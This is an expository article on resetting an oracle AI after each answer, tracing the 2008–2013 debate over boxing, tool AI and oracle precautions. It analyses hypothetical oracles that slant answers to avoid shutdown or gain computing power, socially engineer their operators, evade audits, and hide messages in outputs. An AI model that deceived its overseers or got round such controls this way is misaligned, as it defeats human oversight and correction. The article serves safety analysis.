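# Resetting an Oracle AI After Every Answer

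## Oracle AI and the debate of 2010 to 2013

An oracle AI is an AI system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. It returns text, and any further effects come from people acting on what they read. The idea appealed to people who worried about superintelligence, meaning a system far better than any human at almost every intellectual task. It seemed to offer a way to use such a system without the danger of letting it act.

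The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the entry *Oracle AI* in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum. Bostrom and two Oxford colleagues later examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. One of the precautions they published, suggested by another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, was to reset the oracle after every run. A run lasts from when the oracle receives one question to when it gives one answer, and a reset restores the oracle to its state before that question.

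### Why an oracle looked safer

Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and with sovereign AIs, which act on their own goals. A superintelligence with access to a factory would have many physical ways to escape its builders' control. An oracle lacks these because it has only a text channel, with no limbs or factory. Armstrong considers this a definite gain, even though an oracle could still escape in other ways.

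Armstrong also argues that builders with opposing values could agree on how to specify a safe oracle. If libertarians, communists, Kantians, environmentalists and neo-Nazis each built an autonomous AI that they regarded as safe, each group would have to write most of its values into its machine, and the machines would differ accordingly. If each group built a safe oracle instead, all of them would specify that the system stay in its box and answer questions accurately. The difference between Hitler and Gandhi, as Armstrong puts it, does not matter here. He compares the two tasks using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a given description. A full account of any group's values would be very long and the oracle's specification is short, so by this measure a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder than a safe oracle. He adds that one can accept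 the general point without taking the measure too literally.

The argument works better for building an oracle than for using one. A pacifist and a general might want the same machine and still fear the questions the other would ask it. The specification is also short only when written in English. Later in the same chapter, Armstrong explains that programmers would have to define the oracle (including its copies and near-copies), the box, and "staying in the box", so that waste heat may leave the box but a laser beam may not. He also calls the problem of giving an oracle goals that provably rule out harm "not much simpler" than the same problem for AI in general, which is hard to reconcile with "many orders of magnitude". The argument still supports a narrower but useful claim, that opposed groups could work on the oracle problem together because none of them would first have to win an argument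 about values.

### How answers could do harm

The worry is that a very capable system with goals of its own could pursue them through its answers. Writers on the subject often model a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the system tries to make as high as it can on average. A goal in this sense need not involve anything like desire. A chess program might give 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss. It would then prefer a certain draw, worth 0.5, to a gamble with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, worth 0.4. In symbols, the system picks the action *a* (for an oracle, an answer) that maximizes the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action and U(*o*) is that outcome's number.

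Accuracy is the obvious thing to reward in an oracle, so its designers need an accuracy metric, a rule for scoring its answers. For a yes-or-no forecast, one common choice is 1 − (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability the oracle stated and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose people ask whether a certain bank will fail this year, and the chance is 60% as long as the answer causes no panic. An oracle that reports 0.6 can expect a score of 0.76. If a report of 0.99 would frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, making the bank certain to fail, that report would score 0.9999. The formula does not account for harm to depositors, so an oracle that maximised this score and could foresee the panic would give the answer that ruins the bank, even if it had no hostility to anyone and never left its box.

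People who read an oracle's answers are also vulnerable to social engineering, which works by persuading or deceiving people rather than by technical means. For example, a caller might claim to be from the IT department and talk an employee into reading out her password. Armstrong considers social engineering an oracle's fastest way of gaining power. The oracle could promise a world without poverty or disease in exchange for its freedom, or provide brilliant technology with a flaw that nobody can detect. It might also become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off.

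As evidence that text alone can be enough, he cites games that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (a non-profit concerned with AI risk), had played against volunteers. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI, and the volunteers, acting as gatekeepers, stood to earn $10 for keeping him in. They let him out in three of the five games. Five games without a real AI are weak evidence of how actual guards would behave, but they do count against the assumption that a person who has resolved to keep an AI boxed will succeed.

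### The works in order

The debate started online on 31 August 2008, when Yudkowsky (2008) posted *Dreams of Friendliness*. The essay discussed a proposal he often heard, that a superintelligence that only answered questions would need no goals. Two years later, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2010) published *The singularity* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He considered whether people could confine an advanced AI to a simulated world from which nothing leaks out.

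On 11 May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected a related proposal called tool AI, a system that computes and displays results for people to use but does not itself act on them. Yudkowsky replied at length. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, traces the idea of tool AI to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

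*Tools versus agents*, a forum post about Karnofsky's critique, quotes his two-step definition in full. A tool AI calculates which action would do most to raise some chosen quantity, then summarises the calculation for its user, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives. An agent AI makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans a route far better than he can but leaves the driver free to ignore it. Tools and oracles overlap a good deal, but the definition of an oracle covers only the channel between the machine and the world and leaves open what happens inside the machine, whereas Karnofsky's definition describes what the program does with its calculations.

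The journal *Minds and Machines* accepted *Thinking inside the box* on 24 May 2012, less than two weeks after Karnofsky's essay appeared, and published it in June. Armstrong's manuscript for his later chapter cites the joint paper as a work of 2011, so the paper was not a response to Karnofsky. The chapter, which covers the same topics in a dozen pages, came out in 2013 in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Vincent Müller.

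### What the 2012 paper assumed about the machine

Nobody in 2012 knew how to build a superintelligent oracle, so Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom made three assumptions about its design in order to discuss precautions. The oracle runs on a bounded physical machine, such as a computer in a known place. Its operators can shut it off or reset it and then restart it easily. The background information it needs about the world to answer well is stored in a separate module that it can read but cannot write to.

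Boxing requires the first assumption, because nobody can confine a program that has spread over a network. Ord's proposal depends on the other two. If a restart took months or damaged the machine, operators might reset the oracle once in an emergency, but they probably wouldn't do it after every answer.

The read-only module lets operators erase the oracle's memory of the last question without erasing the enormous stock of facts it needs to be useful. If the oracle kept everything in one store, they would have to sort what it knew before the question from what it had picked up since, and they might miss some trace of the run. With a separate module, they can discard the entire working state, reconnect the module and ask the next question. Because the oracle cannot write to the module, it also cannot leave notes there for a later run. Operators could get a similar result by copying the entire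 machine before each question and restoring the copy afterwards, but the facts would then stay fixed along with everything else. A detachable module lets them update the facts without changing the reasoning part.

The paper stipulates these conditions. It does not show that a superintelligence would divide neatly into a part that reasons and a part that stores facts, and a design in which learning and reasoning shared the same memory would not meet the third condition.

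### Three groups of precautions

Armstrong sorts the precautions he and his co-authors examined into capability control, motivational control, and checks and balances. He recommends that operators use several at once.

Checks and balances are ways to catch a misbehaving oracle. The most promising is a random audit. People ask the oracle questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time, and choose which answers to verify only after it has responded. If a thousand audited answers are all right, the true rate of bad answers is very probably below 0.3%, however many questions the oracle has answered. An audit that size would probably still miss a single decisive lie among a million honest answers. Armstrong also considers putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate, since a lie would then succeed only if they all told the same one. He has less faith in "honey-pots",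 forbidden resources that testers leave within reach as bait. These may expose a system early in its development, but a superintelligent one would recognise the trap.

Motivational control means shaping what a system aims at. Programmers might write explicit rules, train the system with human feedback, or specify a utility function. Armstrong argues that training is much easier than specifying a safe utility function, but that it is far harder to inspect the trained system and confirm that it learned what was intended. Training an oracle on human approval also gives it practice in social engineering, because it is rewarded for learning which responses please the people who give the rewards. With a utility function, designers could at least discount the future steeply, so that distant outcomes count for almost nothing and the oracle gains little from long plans. Armstrong expects most of the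 progress to come from motivational control, and says that a complete solution there would solve the whole oracle problem.

Capability control means limiting what a system can do, know or output. The physical measures are a cage that blocks radio signals, a lack of moving parts under the oracle's control, and perhaps explosives and a concrete bunker. Armstrong prefers crude barriers to sophisticated ones because a superintelligence might use a blinking light to hack a complex electronic lock, but it cannot break down a wall without limbs.

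The other kind of capability control, which he calls epistemic, limits what the oracle knows and says. Operators can restrict its output, for instance to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". A choice among three answers carries at most about 1.6 bits, while a probability to three significant figures has at least 900 possible values, or nearly 10 bits, which leaves much more room for a hidden message. Short answers slow down attempts at persuasion, but an oracle can still steer people through the content of its answers.

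Resetting belongs in this epistemic group because it removes the oracle's knowledge of earlier runs but leaves the goals its builders gave it unchanged. Armstrong ranks it as the most useful epistemic measure after limits on output, ahead of running the oracle inside nested layers of simulated reality and restricting the information it receives. He explains briefly that a reset prevents certain types of long-term plan from emerging.

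## The case for resetting: the faults it removes

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe the reset in a short subsection of *Thinking inside the box*, "Resetting the OAI after each run" (OAI stands for oracle AI). Operators ask a question, get an answer and then reset the OAI. If they need more, they write a new question and start a new run.

Suppose engineers ask an oracle why a turbine blade keeps cracking, and it replies that the alloy is too brittle at high temperatures. In an ordinary conversation, they would then ask which alloy to use instead, and the oracle would still remember the first exchange. Under Ord's procedure, the oracle is reset before the second question, so the engineers have to describe the blade again. They also have to decide whether to mention the first answer, since doing so would give the oracle back some of the information the reset removed.

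Restoring software to a saved state is routine, and people might do it to an AI for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong points out that if an AI could tire or lose motivation as people do, its owners could save a copy at its peak and reload it whenever the AI began to weaken. Reloading also restores any mistake in the saved copy's goals, so a reset cannot repair a faulty oracle. It can erase what the oracle learned during a run and cancel anything the oracle stood to gain afterwards. The main arguments in the 2012 subsection depend on cancelling those gains.

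### Where the idea came from

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom credit Ord with the reset. Six years later, the mathematician Olle Häggström credited him with a more specific proposal in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (2018), in which the oracle can only answer yes or no and its operators reset it after every answer. Ord does not seem to have published his own account, so both attributions are second-hand, and it is unclear whether he proposed the two restrictions together.

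A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so people would need about 20 runs to pick out one possibility from a million (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576). Resetting alone doesn't limit the length of an answer, so a single run could produce a 300-page book. The 2012 arguments for resetting apply to answers of any length. Häggström examines what an unfriendly oracle could smuggle out in single bits, and reaches no firm verdict on whether it would succeed.

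Two other writers on confinement, Chalmers and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, do not seem to have independently proposed a reset after every answer. Chalmers suggested a simulated world without leaks. Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) responded to Chalmers with a protocol for more secure confinement. A press account of Yampolskiy's ideas, HotAir's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012), mentions hitting a "reset" button regularly, but as a last resort alongside slowing the processor and cutting the power.

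### An oracle that values its own survival

Builders might accidentally give an oracle a utility function that overvalues outcomes in which its own thread of experience continues. A thread of experience is a series of states, each of which develops from the previous one and retains its memories.

An oracle with this fault has a reason to plan for its survival and can use its answers to do so. Suppose a foundation asks whether a line of cancer research is worth continuing, and the honest answer is no. If the oracle says so, the foundation may close the project and switch the oracle off. If it instead reports that the early results are promising but need several more years of analysis, it will probably keep running.

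Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of a reset. Let *A* be the expected accuracy of an answer, *P* the probability that the oracle's thread continues afterwards, and *V* the value the oracle places on continuing. The oracle picks the answer with the highest *A* + *V* × *P*. Suppose that *V* is 2, so that certain survival counts for twice as much as a perfectly accurate answer. An honest report has an accuracy of 0.95 and a 20% chance of keeping the oracle running, which gives 0.95 + 0.4 = 1.35. The encouraging report has an accuracy of 0.60 and a 90% chance of keeping it running, which gives 0.60 + 1.8 = 2.40, so the oracle chooses the encouraging report and misleads the foundation.

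If operators reset the oracle after every answer, the thread ends whichever report it gives. *P* is then zero in both cases, and the honest report scores higher, 0.95 to 0.60. The oracle would still value its own continuation highly, but no answer could bring it about. Raising *V* from 2 to a million would make no difference, because *V* is multiplied by zero.

In this example, the reset completely removes the oracle's motive to plan for its survival. Operators do not have to know how strongly the oracle values its survival, or even whether it does. This is useful if the builders trained the oracle and cannot easily inspect what it learned. The argument does not apply to an oracle that values the existence of other systems like itself, since those systems may well survive the reset.

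Success also depends on resetting the oracle whatever it answers. Suppose the oracle replies that it is one step from a cure and will lose its progress if reset. With *V* at 2, a 10% chance of persuading the operators to wait is worth 0.2, enough to justify a moderate loss of accuracy. With *V* at 1,000, a 0.1% chance is worth as much as a perfect answer. An oracle that strongly overvalues its survival would therefore give up accuracy for even a slight chance of avoiding the reset.

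An oracle could also prolong its thread by taking a very long time to answer, because a run lasts until the answer arrives. A time limit would deal with this, and an automatic reset would deal with the persuasion problem by removing the operators' choice. The 2012 paper assumes a machine that people can stop and restart at will, so both are fairly easy to add.

The alternative is to write the limit into the oracle's goals, for instance with a rule that nothing after the answer counts. Armstrong explains that such rules are hard to write because programmers would have to give the oracle a correct understanding of time, and an oracle that could redefine its own chronology would be a security risk. Many human terms also depend on time, so an oracle that redefined a duration could change the meaning of other rules. A reset avoids much of this difficulty because a clock outside the box can trigger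 it, whether or not the oracle shares its operators' definition of "after".

### An oracle that wants more computing power

An oracle that does not value its survival could still seek resources if its builders chose a naive accuracy metric. A metric can ignore the harm an answer does, as the forecast of the bank failure showed. It can also fail to specify when scoring ends.

Suppose operators ask for the probability that a dam would fail in a strong earthquake. The oracle gives the best estimate its computer allows, but a larger computer would let it run a finer simulation and improve the estimate. If the metric keeps scoring the oracle's current estimate after the operators have moved on to other questions, a larger computer would still raise the oracle's score.

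The LessWrong entry *Oracle AI* gives an extreme example of this reasoning. An oracle that aims at correct beliefs might conclude that it could answer a question more accurately by turning all the matter outside its box into computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible), which would kill everything alive.

A boxed oracle cannot rearrange matter, but it can influence people who buy computers. If it communicates only through its answers, any computing power it gains through an answer arrives after that answer has gone out. This is too late to improve that answer, but the extra power could still help with an earlier question that the metric continues to score.

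In an example with invented figures, more computing power would raise the oracle's accuracy on question 1 from 0.90 to 0.99. Operators then ask question 2, about how a research institute should spend its budget. Slanting its answer towards buying computers gives the oracle a 10% chance of getting that power, but lowers its accuracy on question 2 by 0.005. The expected gain on question 1 is 0.10 × (0.99 − 0.90) = 0.009, so slanting the answer raises the oracle's expected total accuracy by 0.009 − 0.005 = 0.004.

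Operators would find a slant of this size very hard to notice. Suppose accuracy means the share of right answers, an honest oracle is right 90% of the time, and the faulty one slants all its answers equally. An audit of a thousand answers would then find about 105 errors on average, instead of 100. Chance alone typically moves that count up or down by 9 or 10, so the extra five would not stand out.

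The incentive also grows as the oracle answers more questions. With one earlier question still open, slanting an answer benefits the oracle only if the chance of winning the computing power is above about 5.6% (0.005 divided by 0.09). If 50 earlier questions are open and each would improve by the same amount, a chance of just over 0.1% is enough. An oracle could therefore answer honestly during a week of testing and start slanting its answers a month later without any change in its goals. In this example, resetting after every answer is much better than resetting occasionally, because it stops old questions from accumulating.

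| Situation when the oracle answers | Expected gain on earlier questions | Cost in accuracy now | Net result of slanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier question still counts | 0.009 | 0.005 | +0.004 |
| Fifty earlier questions still count | 0.450 | 0.005 | +0.445 |
| After a reset, with no earlier question counting | 0 | 0.005 | −0.005 |

The last row holds only if question 1 no longer counts towards the score in the second run. A reset does not guarantee this, because the accuracy metric is part of the machine that the operators restore, and the outcome depends on what that metric measures. If it scores the estimates currently in the oracle's working memory, the reset deletes the estimate for the dam, so the 0.009 disappears and the oracle scores higher by answering honestly.

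If the metric instead adds up the accuracy of every answer the machine has ever given, the reset removes only the oracle's memory of question 1. The restarted oracle could still infer that its operators had probably asked something before, and that with enough power it could find the old question in their files and improve on the answer. If it thought there was an 80% chance that one such question existed, its expected gain from slanting would be 0.8 × 0.009 = 0.0072, which is still more than the 0.005 it would lose. To prevent this, the builders would have to limit the score to a single run. That limit would remove the incentive even without a reset, so here the reset is most useful in case the builders forget to set the limit.

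A commenter on *Oracle paper*, an online post about a later oracle design, describes a similar problem in which an oracle answers every question with the same message. The message would win the oracle the maximum reward once a person read it, and someone eventually would, however rarely people read the answers. Repeating one message takes no memory, so a reset would not stop an oracle from doing this if its reward extended across many questions.

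### Keeping a technical oracle inside a simulated world

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also describe resetting as support for another precaution, running the oracle inside a simulated world. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, say the purpose of such worlds is to let people observe and model the system's behaviour even if its capabilities expand. A simulated world might also keep the oracle ignorant of our world, including its operators and their society, which would make it harder for the oracle to manipulate them.

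The 2012 paper is skeptical of simulated worlds in general. One difficulty is that an oracle needs to know about our world to answer most of the questions people care about. It cannot forecast an election without information about voters, or an epidemic without information about how people live and travel. Each time its builders give it such information, they reveal more of what the simulation is meant to hide.

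An oracle that answers only technical questions is a better candidate for resetting, because it can calculate the load on a beam without knowing who will cross the bridge. In his chapter, Armstrong makes a similar exception for nested simulations, which he considers useful for a highly technical oracle that is asked highly technical questions.

Even technical questions can contain clues about the world outside the simulation. A question about a bridge might give the strength of gravity, one about paint for a ship's hull might mention salt water, and one about a pump that a single person can work by hand might hint at how strong people are. An oracle that remembered all three could start to piece together what that world is like. If the operators reset it after each answer, it would have only one of these clues at a time.

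Suppose the oracle starts with a million possible outside worlds, and each question lets it rule out half of those that remain. After 20 questions without a reset, about one would remain. If it were reset after each answer, it would start every run with a million and end with 500,000. Operators would also have to keep information about our world out of the facts they supply in the read-only module, because a reset does not remove those facts.

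Real questions will not divide the possibilities so neatly, and a single one might reveal far more than the person who wrote it intended. Armstrong explains this using Kolmogorov complexity, which a reasoner could in principle use to pick the simplest explanation of what it has been told. Nobody can compute this measure exactly, but a superintelligence would approximate it better than its operators could. Except in certain closed situations, the operators could not know how much they had revealed, or even that they had made a mistake. Resetting keeps clues from building up across runs, but it does not limit how much the oracle can infer from one question.

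### Which long-term plans a reset prevents

The same worry about unintended clues helps explain why Armstrong ranks resetting above restricting the oracle's input, since an oracle could deduce a lot from whatever people did tell it. Resetting also doesn't depend on the subject of the questions, which is a good reason to rank it above simulated layers. Armstrong cites the longer paper with Sandberg and Bostrom for the ranking itself.

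Armstrong does not list the "certain types of long term plans" that he expects a reset to prevent, but the faults in the 2012 subsection provide two examples. An oracle might plan to keep itself running or to obtain computing power for unanswered questions. In each case it gives a worse answer now to gain a benefit later, and it has no reason to follow the plan if the reset cancels that benefit.

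Sarma and Hay summarize the purpose more broadly, saying that a reset would prevent an oracle from engaging in long-term social engineering by manipulating its answers. This is partly right. An oracle that tried to win a research director's trust over 50 answers before asking for internet access would need to keep track of what it had promised, which arguments had worked and how much the director trusted it. A reset after every answer would erase that record, and a campaign that relied on it would probably fail.

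Resetting would not stop a campaign that each run could work out for itself. Suppose every run independently judged it useful to make people more dependent on oracles, and recommended whatever would have that effect. The runs would then push in the same direction without remembering or communicating with one another. Armstrong's phrase "certain types" allows for this possibility, but Sarma and Hay's summary does not.

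A reset erases whatever the oracle has learned about the people questioning it, which is the benefit many readers would think of first. The arguments about survival and computing power would hold even if the oracle had learned nothing about its users.

Resetting may also make random audits more reliable. Armstrong warns against using special test questions, because an oracle that can tell which questions people will check may answer those differently. An oracle with a long memory could look for patterns in what its operators had checked, such as a habit of verifying short calculations and accepting long ones. After a reset it would have no such history, although the wording of the current question might still reveal that it is a test.

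Operators could also ask the same question in two separate runs and compare the answers, knowing that the second run has no memory of the first. This would be a weaker check than Armstrong's comparison of several oracles, because he wants those oracles to be quite different, preferably with different motivations. Two runs of the same machine start from the same state with the same goals, so a lie that served those goals in the first run would probably serve them in the second.

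## The case against: goals and answers outlast the reset

A reset restores an oracle's goals along with everything else, so a goal that extends beyond the current run is still in place when the next question arrives. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom themselves say the precaution is useless if an oracle values the existence of "some sort of OAI, similar to itself".

The debate over oracles and tools produced a different objection, which applies regardless of what the oracle values. A single answer can contain a complete plan, and resetting the oracle afterward does not change what happens when someone carries the plan out.

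### Oracles that value more than their own thread

A reset ends an oracle's stream of experience, but the restored machine has the same program, the same goals and every memory the oracle had before the question. An oracle that valued any machine with those features would lose very little in a reset. Similarly, a patient who wakes from surgery with no memory of the past hour has lost that hour, but hardly anyone would say that she died and someone else took her place.

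When the foundation asks about its cancer research, a reset doesn't change the scores if its oracle values having a machine like itself in operation. The encouraging report still beats the honest one, 2.40 to 1.35.

An oracle could also value some state of the world that has nothing to do with its survival. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky imagines a careless design that ends with a universe full of tiny users who ask tiny questions and receive fast answers that use few resources. Designers might cause something like this by rewarding the number of questions answered promptly by any machine, anywhere. An answer that led people to build more question-answering machines would then raise the oracle's score, even if the oracle had been reset before they were built.

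Suppose, for illustration, that slanting an answer lowers the oracle's accuracy score by 0.1 and creates a 1% chance of a later benefit worth 100. Let *w* be the weight the oracle gives that benefit, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full). The expected gain from slanting is 0.01 × 100 × *w*, or *w*, so it outweighs the lost accuracy whenever *w* exceeds 0.1. The reset makes *w* zero only if the oracle cares about nothing beyond its own thread.

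| What the oracle values after its answer | *w* without a reset | *w* with a reset | What the reset does to this motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, including its own continuation | 0 | 0 | There is no motive to remove |
| Only the continuation of its own thread | 1 | 0 | Removes it |
| Similar systems, or outcomes in the world | 1 | 1 | Leaves it unchanged |

A real system might combine these values. If an oracle gave the benefit a weight of 0.6 for the sake of its own thread and 0.05 for the sake of similar machines, *w* would be 0.65 without a reset and 0.05 with one. With the reset, it would answer honestly, because 0.05 is below the threshold. Calling the reset "useless" is therefore a little too strong when an oracle cares only slightly about its successors.

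The threshold depends on the size of the later benefit, though. If that benefit were 1,000 instead of 100, the oracle would gain by slanting its answer at any weight above 0.01, so the remaining 0.05 would be enough. So the same oracle might answer honestly about a bridge but slant its advice on how many oracles a government should build.

Operators might try to test which kind of oracle they have by asking it the same questions with and without a reset after each answer, making sure it knows which applies. An oracle that valued only its own thread would slant its answers only when there was no reset. An oracle that valued nothing after its answer would give the same honest answers in both cases, and one that valued similar machines would give the same slanted answers in both. The comparison would therefore reveal the fault that a reset already fixes, but it could not distinguish a harmless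 oracle from one with the fault that a reset doesn't fix.

### Why a partial cure may still be worth having

The best reply to this objection is that designers do not know which kind of oracle they have built, and a reset helps without their having to find out. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it values nothing after its answer, a 30% chance that it values only its own thread, and a 20% chance that it values similar systems or outcomes in the world. A reset would reduce, from 50% to 20%, the chance that the oracle has a motive to slant its answers. On the 2012 paper's assumptions, a restart is also easy.

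How worthwhile the reset is depends on how likely each kind of goal is. If the oracle had a 5% chance of valuing only its own thread and a 45% chance of valuing something wider, the reset would lower the risk only from 50% to 45%. There is some reason to think the wider values are the more likely mistake, because a programmer who wrote a rule about "this system" would probably identify the system by its hardware or its code, and both survive a reset. The reset would help only if the rule identified the system by a particular chain of memories, which is a more unusual rule to write. If the oracle learned its goals in training, nobody can say with much confidence which kind it would acquire.

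An easy partial fix can also do harm if people mistake it for a complete one. Operators who believed resetting had dealt with the oracle's motives might audit fewer answers, or ask questions they would otherwise avoid. The reply works best for operators who follow Armstrong's advice and use several precautions together. Some of those precautions act on the goals themselves, for example by making the oracle discount the future so steeply that *w* is tiny whatever it values.

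### A plan contained in one answer

A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* gave an example of an answer that could keep having effects after it leaves the box. Someone asks how to harvest grain more efficiently, and the AI recommends a robot and offers to write its program. Even if the operators reset the oracle as soon as it delivered the program, the robot would still run whatever the program contained. The commenter thought that any answer that amounted to "run this code" risked letting the AI out. Operators could ban all questions involving computers, but the oracle would be useful in a shrinking part of the world.

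People can carry out a plan just as a robot can. Suppose a city asks an oracle how to rebuild its water supply and receives a ten-year plan. The oracle doesn't need to remember the city during those ten years, because the engineers have the plan and keep track of their progress.

A reset does make such a plan harder to write. Karnofsky, arguing against releasing a supposedly friendly AI on the strength of a theory alone, remarks that complex plans usually fail without feedback. An oracle that is reset cannot watch the first year of building and revise the plan for the second. It would have to foresee what might go wrong, or include instructions for each possibility. Resetting therefore rules out plans that need the oracle's attention along the way, but not those that a sufficiently capable oracle could complete in advance. How many plans remain depends on how much the oracle can work out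 in a single run.

Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay that even an oracle that only answers questions would be a powerful planner. A man who says "7:30" when asked the time has turned his head to look at a watch, a skill he began to learn as an infant, and had earlier chosen and bought the watch. Answering seems effortless rather than goal-directed because all this happens in the background. A superintelligent oracle would likewise have to decide what to study, which lines of thought to pursue and which of the countless possible responses to return. Yudkowsky calls this optimization, meaning hitting a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. Resetting the oracle after it answers does not weaken this search, because the search is already done.

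Yudkowsky is also uneasy about the people who would use an oracle. Politicians can order the use of nuclear weapons they could never have invented, and an oracle would put people in a similar position on any subject they could ask about, directing superhuman abilities with human judgment. An AI that fully shared human values would consider the consequences of its advice and object to the bad ones. He asks whether an oracle would think about those consequences at all, and whether it would care about them as its users do.

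Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, defended a more modest machine in the comments. It would take in data, update an enormous table of probabilities and halt. People would then look up the probability of one event given another. Legg said such a program had no goals and did not "want" to compute more accurately, any more than a file-compression program does. He thought the danger lay in what people did with it, including the temptation to let it collect its own data to improve its forecasts.

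Yudkowsky replied that a predictor good enough to be superintelligent would have to find and run programs that imitated parts of the world. If someone asked it what a hostile AI would do, it might run a hostile AI inside itself, and people inspecting the result might see something designed to influence them. Legg answered that he had a simpler statistical method in mind. Yudkowsky then asked whether that method could discover Newton's laws, since a machine that could not was well short of an oracle. Legg guessed that the simplest version could not, but that another version might approximate the laws' effect.

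The exchange is relevant to resetting because Legg's machine stops after each calculation. Halting is a weaker measure than a reset, since the table would keep what it had learned, but Yudkowsky's objection applies equally to both because the trouble he describes could arise and reach a reader within one calculation. Legg made the machine safer by making it less capable, and neither of them showed how to remove the danger while keeping the full capability.

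### Karnofsky's case for a tool

Karnofsky thought that writers on oracles were wrong to assume an agent. In his view, they described either a hostile agent that people hoped to control by force or one carefully designed to want to be helpful, which would be about as hard to build as a fully friendly AI. He complained that the 2012 oracle paper took the "agent trapped in a box" for granted. The tool he had in mind had no motivation of any kind, so it was neither trapped nor friendly.

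Karnofsky's model for a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. He allows that a utility function could describe this behaviour, as it could any behaviour, but he denies that the program is trying to maximise any single quantity. It might misinterpret a request and rank the wrong route first, but it has no reason to trick the driver into taking it.

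The year before, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had argued about the idea by email, and Karnofsky had sketched the program he had in mind. For each possible action *a*, it computes a score

*S*(*a*) = *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)),

where *D* is a fixed set of data, *f* predicts what would happen if someone took the action, and *U* is a scoring rule that the program constructs from the user's request. It keeps the action with the highest score, and its last line is an instruction to report that action.

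Karnofsky claims that *U* ranks actions for the user and has no influence on how the program reports them. An oracle in the 2012 sense chooses its answer for its effect on the oracle's score. Karnofsky's tool chooses an action by the action's score, then describes it and the main alternatives in a standard format. If he is right, the first objection to resetting does not apply to tools, because the program gives no weight to what happens after its report and *w* is therefore zero with or without a reset.

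He also answered the worry that a tool would grab resources to learn more. Since *D* is fixed, if more data would help the tool do better, its report would state this and suggest how people might collect the data. They could let the tool gather certain kinds of data itself once experience had shown that this was safe. Even if the tool improved its own design, the process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool.

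Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that the tool would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Karnofsky expected a greedy or malicious owner to ask it for superweapons and take over the world. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning owner who let other people place checks on him. Resetting the tool after every answer would not stop a malicious owner, who could read each answer, act on it and ask the next question.

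Tallinn said he worried about the oracle's prediction function, *f*, because all the difficult problems are hidden inside a function that can predict anything. An oracle might have an implicit goal, such as making its answers as likely as possible to be true. He proposed a test for anyone who claimed to have designed a safe one. Suppose people ask it whether P equals NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The designer would have to explain what guarantees that the effort to answer will have no harmful side effects. Karnofsky called this a reasonable test for a designer who feared that an oracle was unsafe, but he regarded prediction as a straightforward calculation. People can estimate what an action would do without performing it, and he saw no reason why a program could not.

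Tallinn also pointed out that a tool could easily be converted into an agent. Someone could write a short "master" program that queried the tool for which data to send over the internet to bring about some result, sent the data, and then repeated the process. His example was a steady fall in the oxygen content of the atmosphere. This is also a serious problem for resetting, because the tool could return to its original state between questions, with no goal and no memory, while the master program kept the goal and continued to query it.

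Karnofsky thought that connecting Google Maps to a car in this way would be neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. Companies have since routinely connected language models to web browsers, email and programming tools, which undermines this part of his argument. It doesn't affect his claim that people could build the tool without the connection.

### Plans that people cannot check

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky in June 2012. His main technical complaint was about the last line of the program. "Report the best action" doesn't specify which details to report, and a superhuman plan might involve billions of them, so the program needs a rule for choosing what to show the user. One natural rule is to pick the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth. That requires the program to model the user's mind and choose words for their effect on it, which is the kind of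 calculation Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

If the rule rewards accurate beliefs about the future, it can favour a forecast that comes true because people believed it, like the warning that ruined the bank. If it rewards good results instead, it can favour a false statement that leads people to do something useful. Yudkowsky argued that Karnofsky's short description had postponed the hard part of the design, though he did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

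A simpler reporting rule would avoid some of this. The tool could print its highest-scoring action and the raw calculation behind it, with no attempt to make either persuasive or clear. The user would then have to check a plan that nobody could have devised. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. In his other example, an oracle supplies a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, and its users cannot confirm by their own reasoning that the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

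In the comments, Karnofsky accepted that a computer might represent the world in ways people could not recognise, but said programmers had often dealt with this successfully by building good displays. Yudkowsky brought up the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to improve film recommendations, as a case where anyone would struggle to say why the winning entry, a blend of 107 algorithms, recommended a given film. Karnofsky guessed that its designers did have good ways of seeing why, and had used them to refine it. Neither man offered evidence on this factual question.

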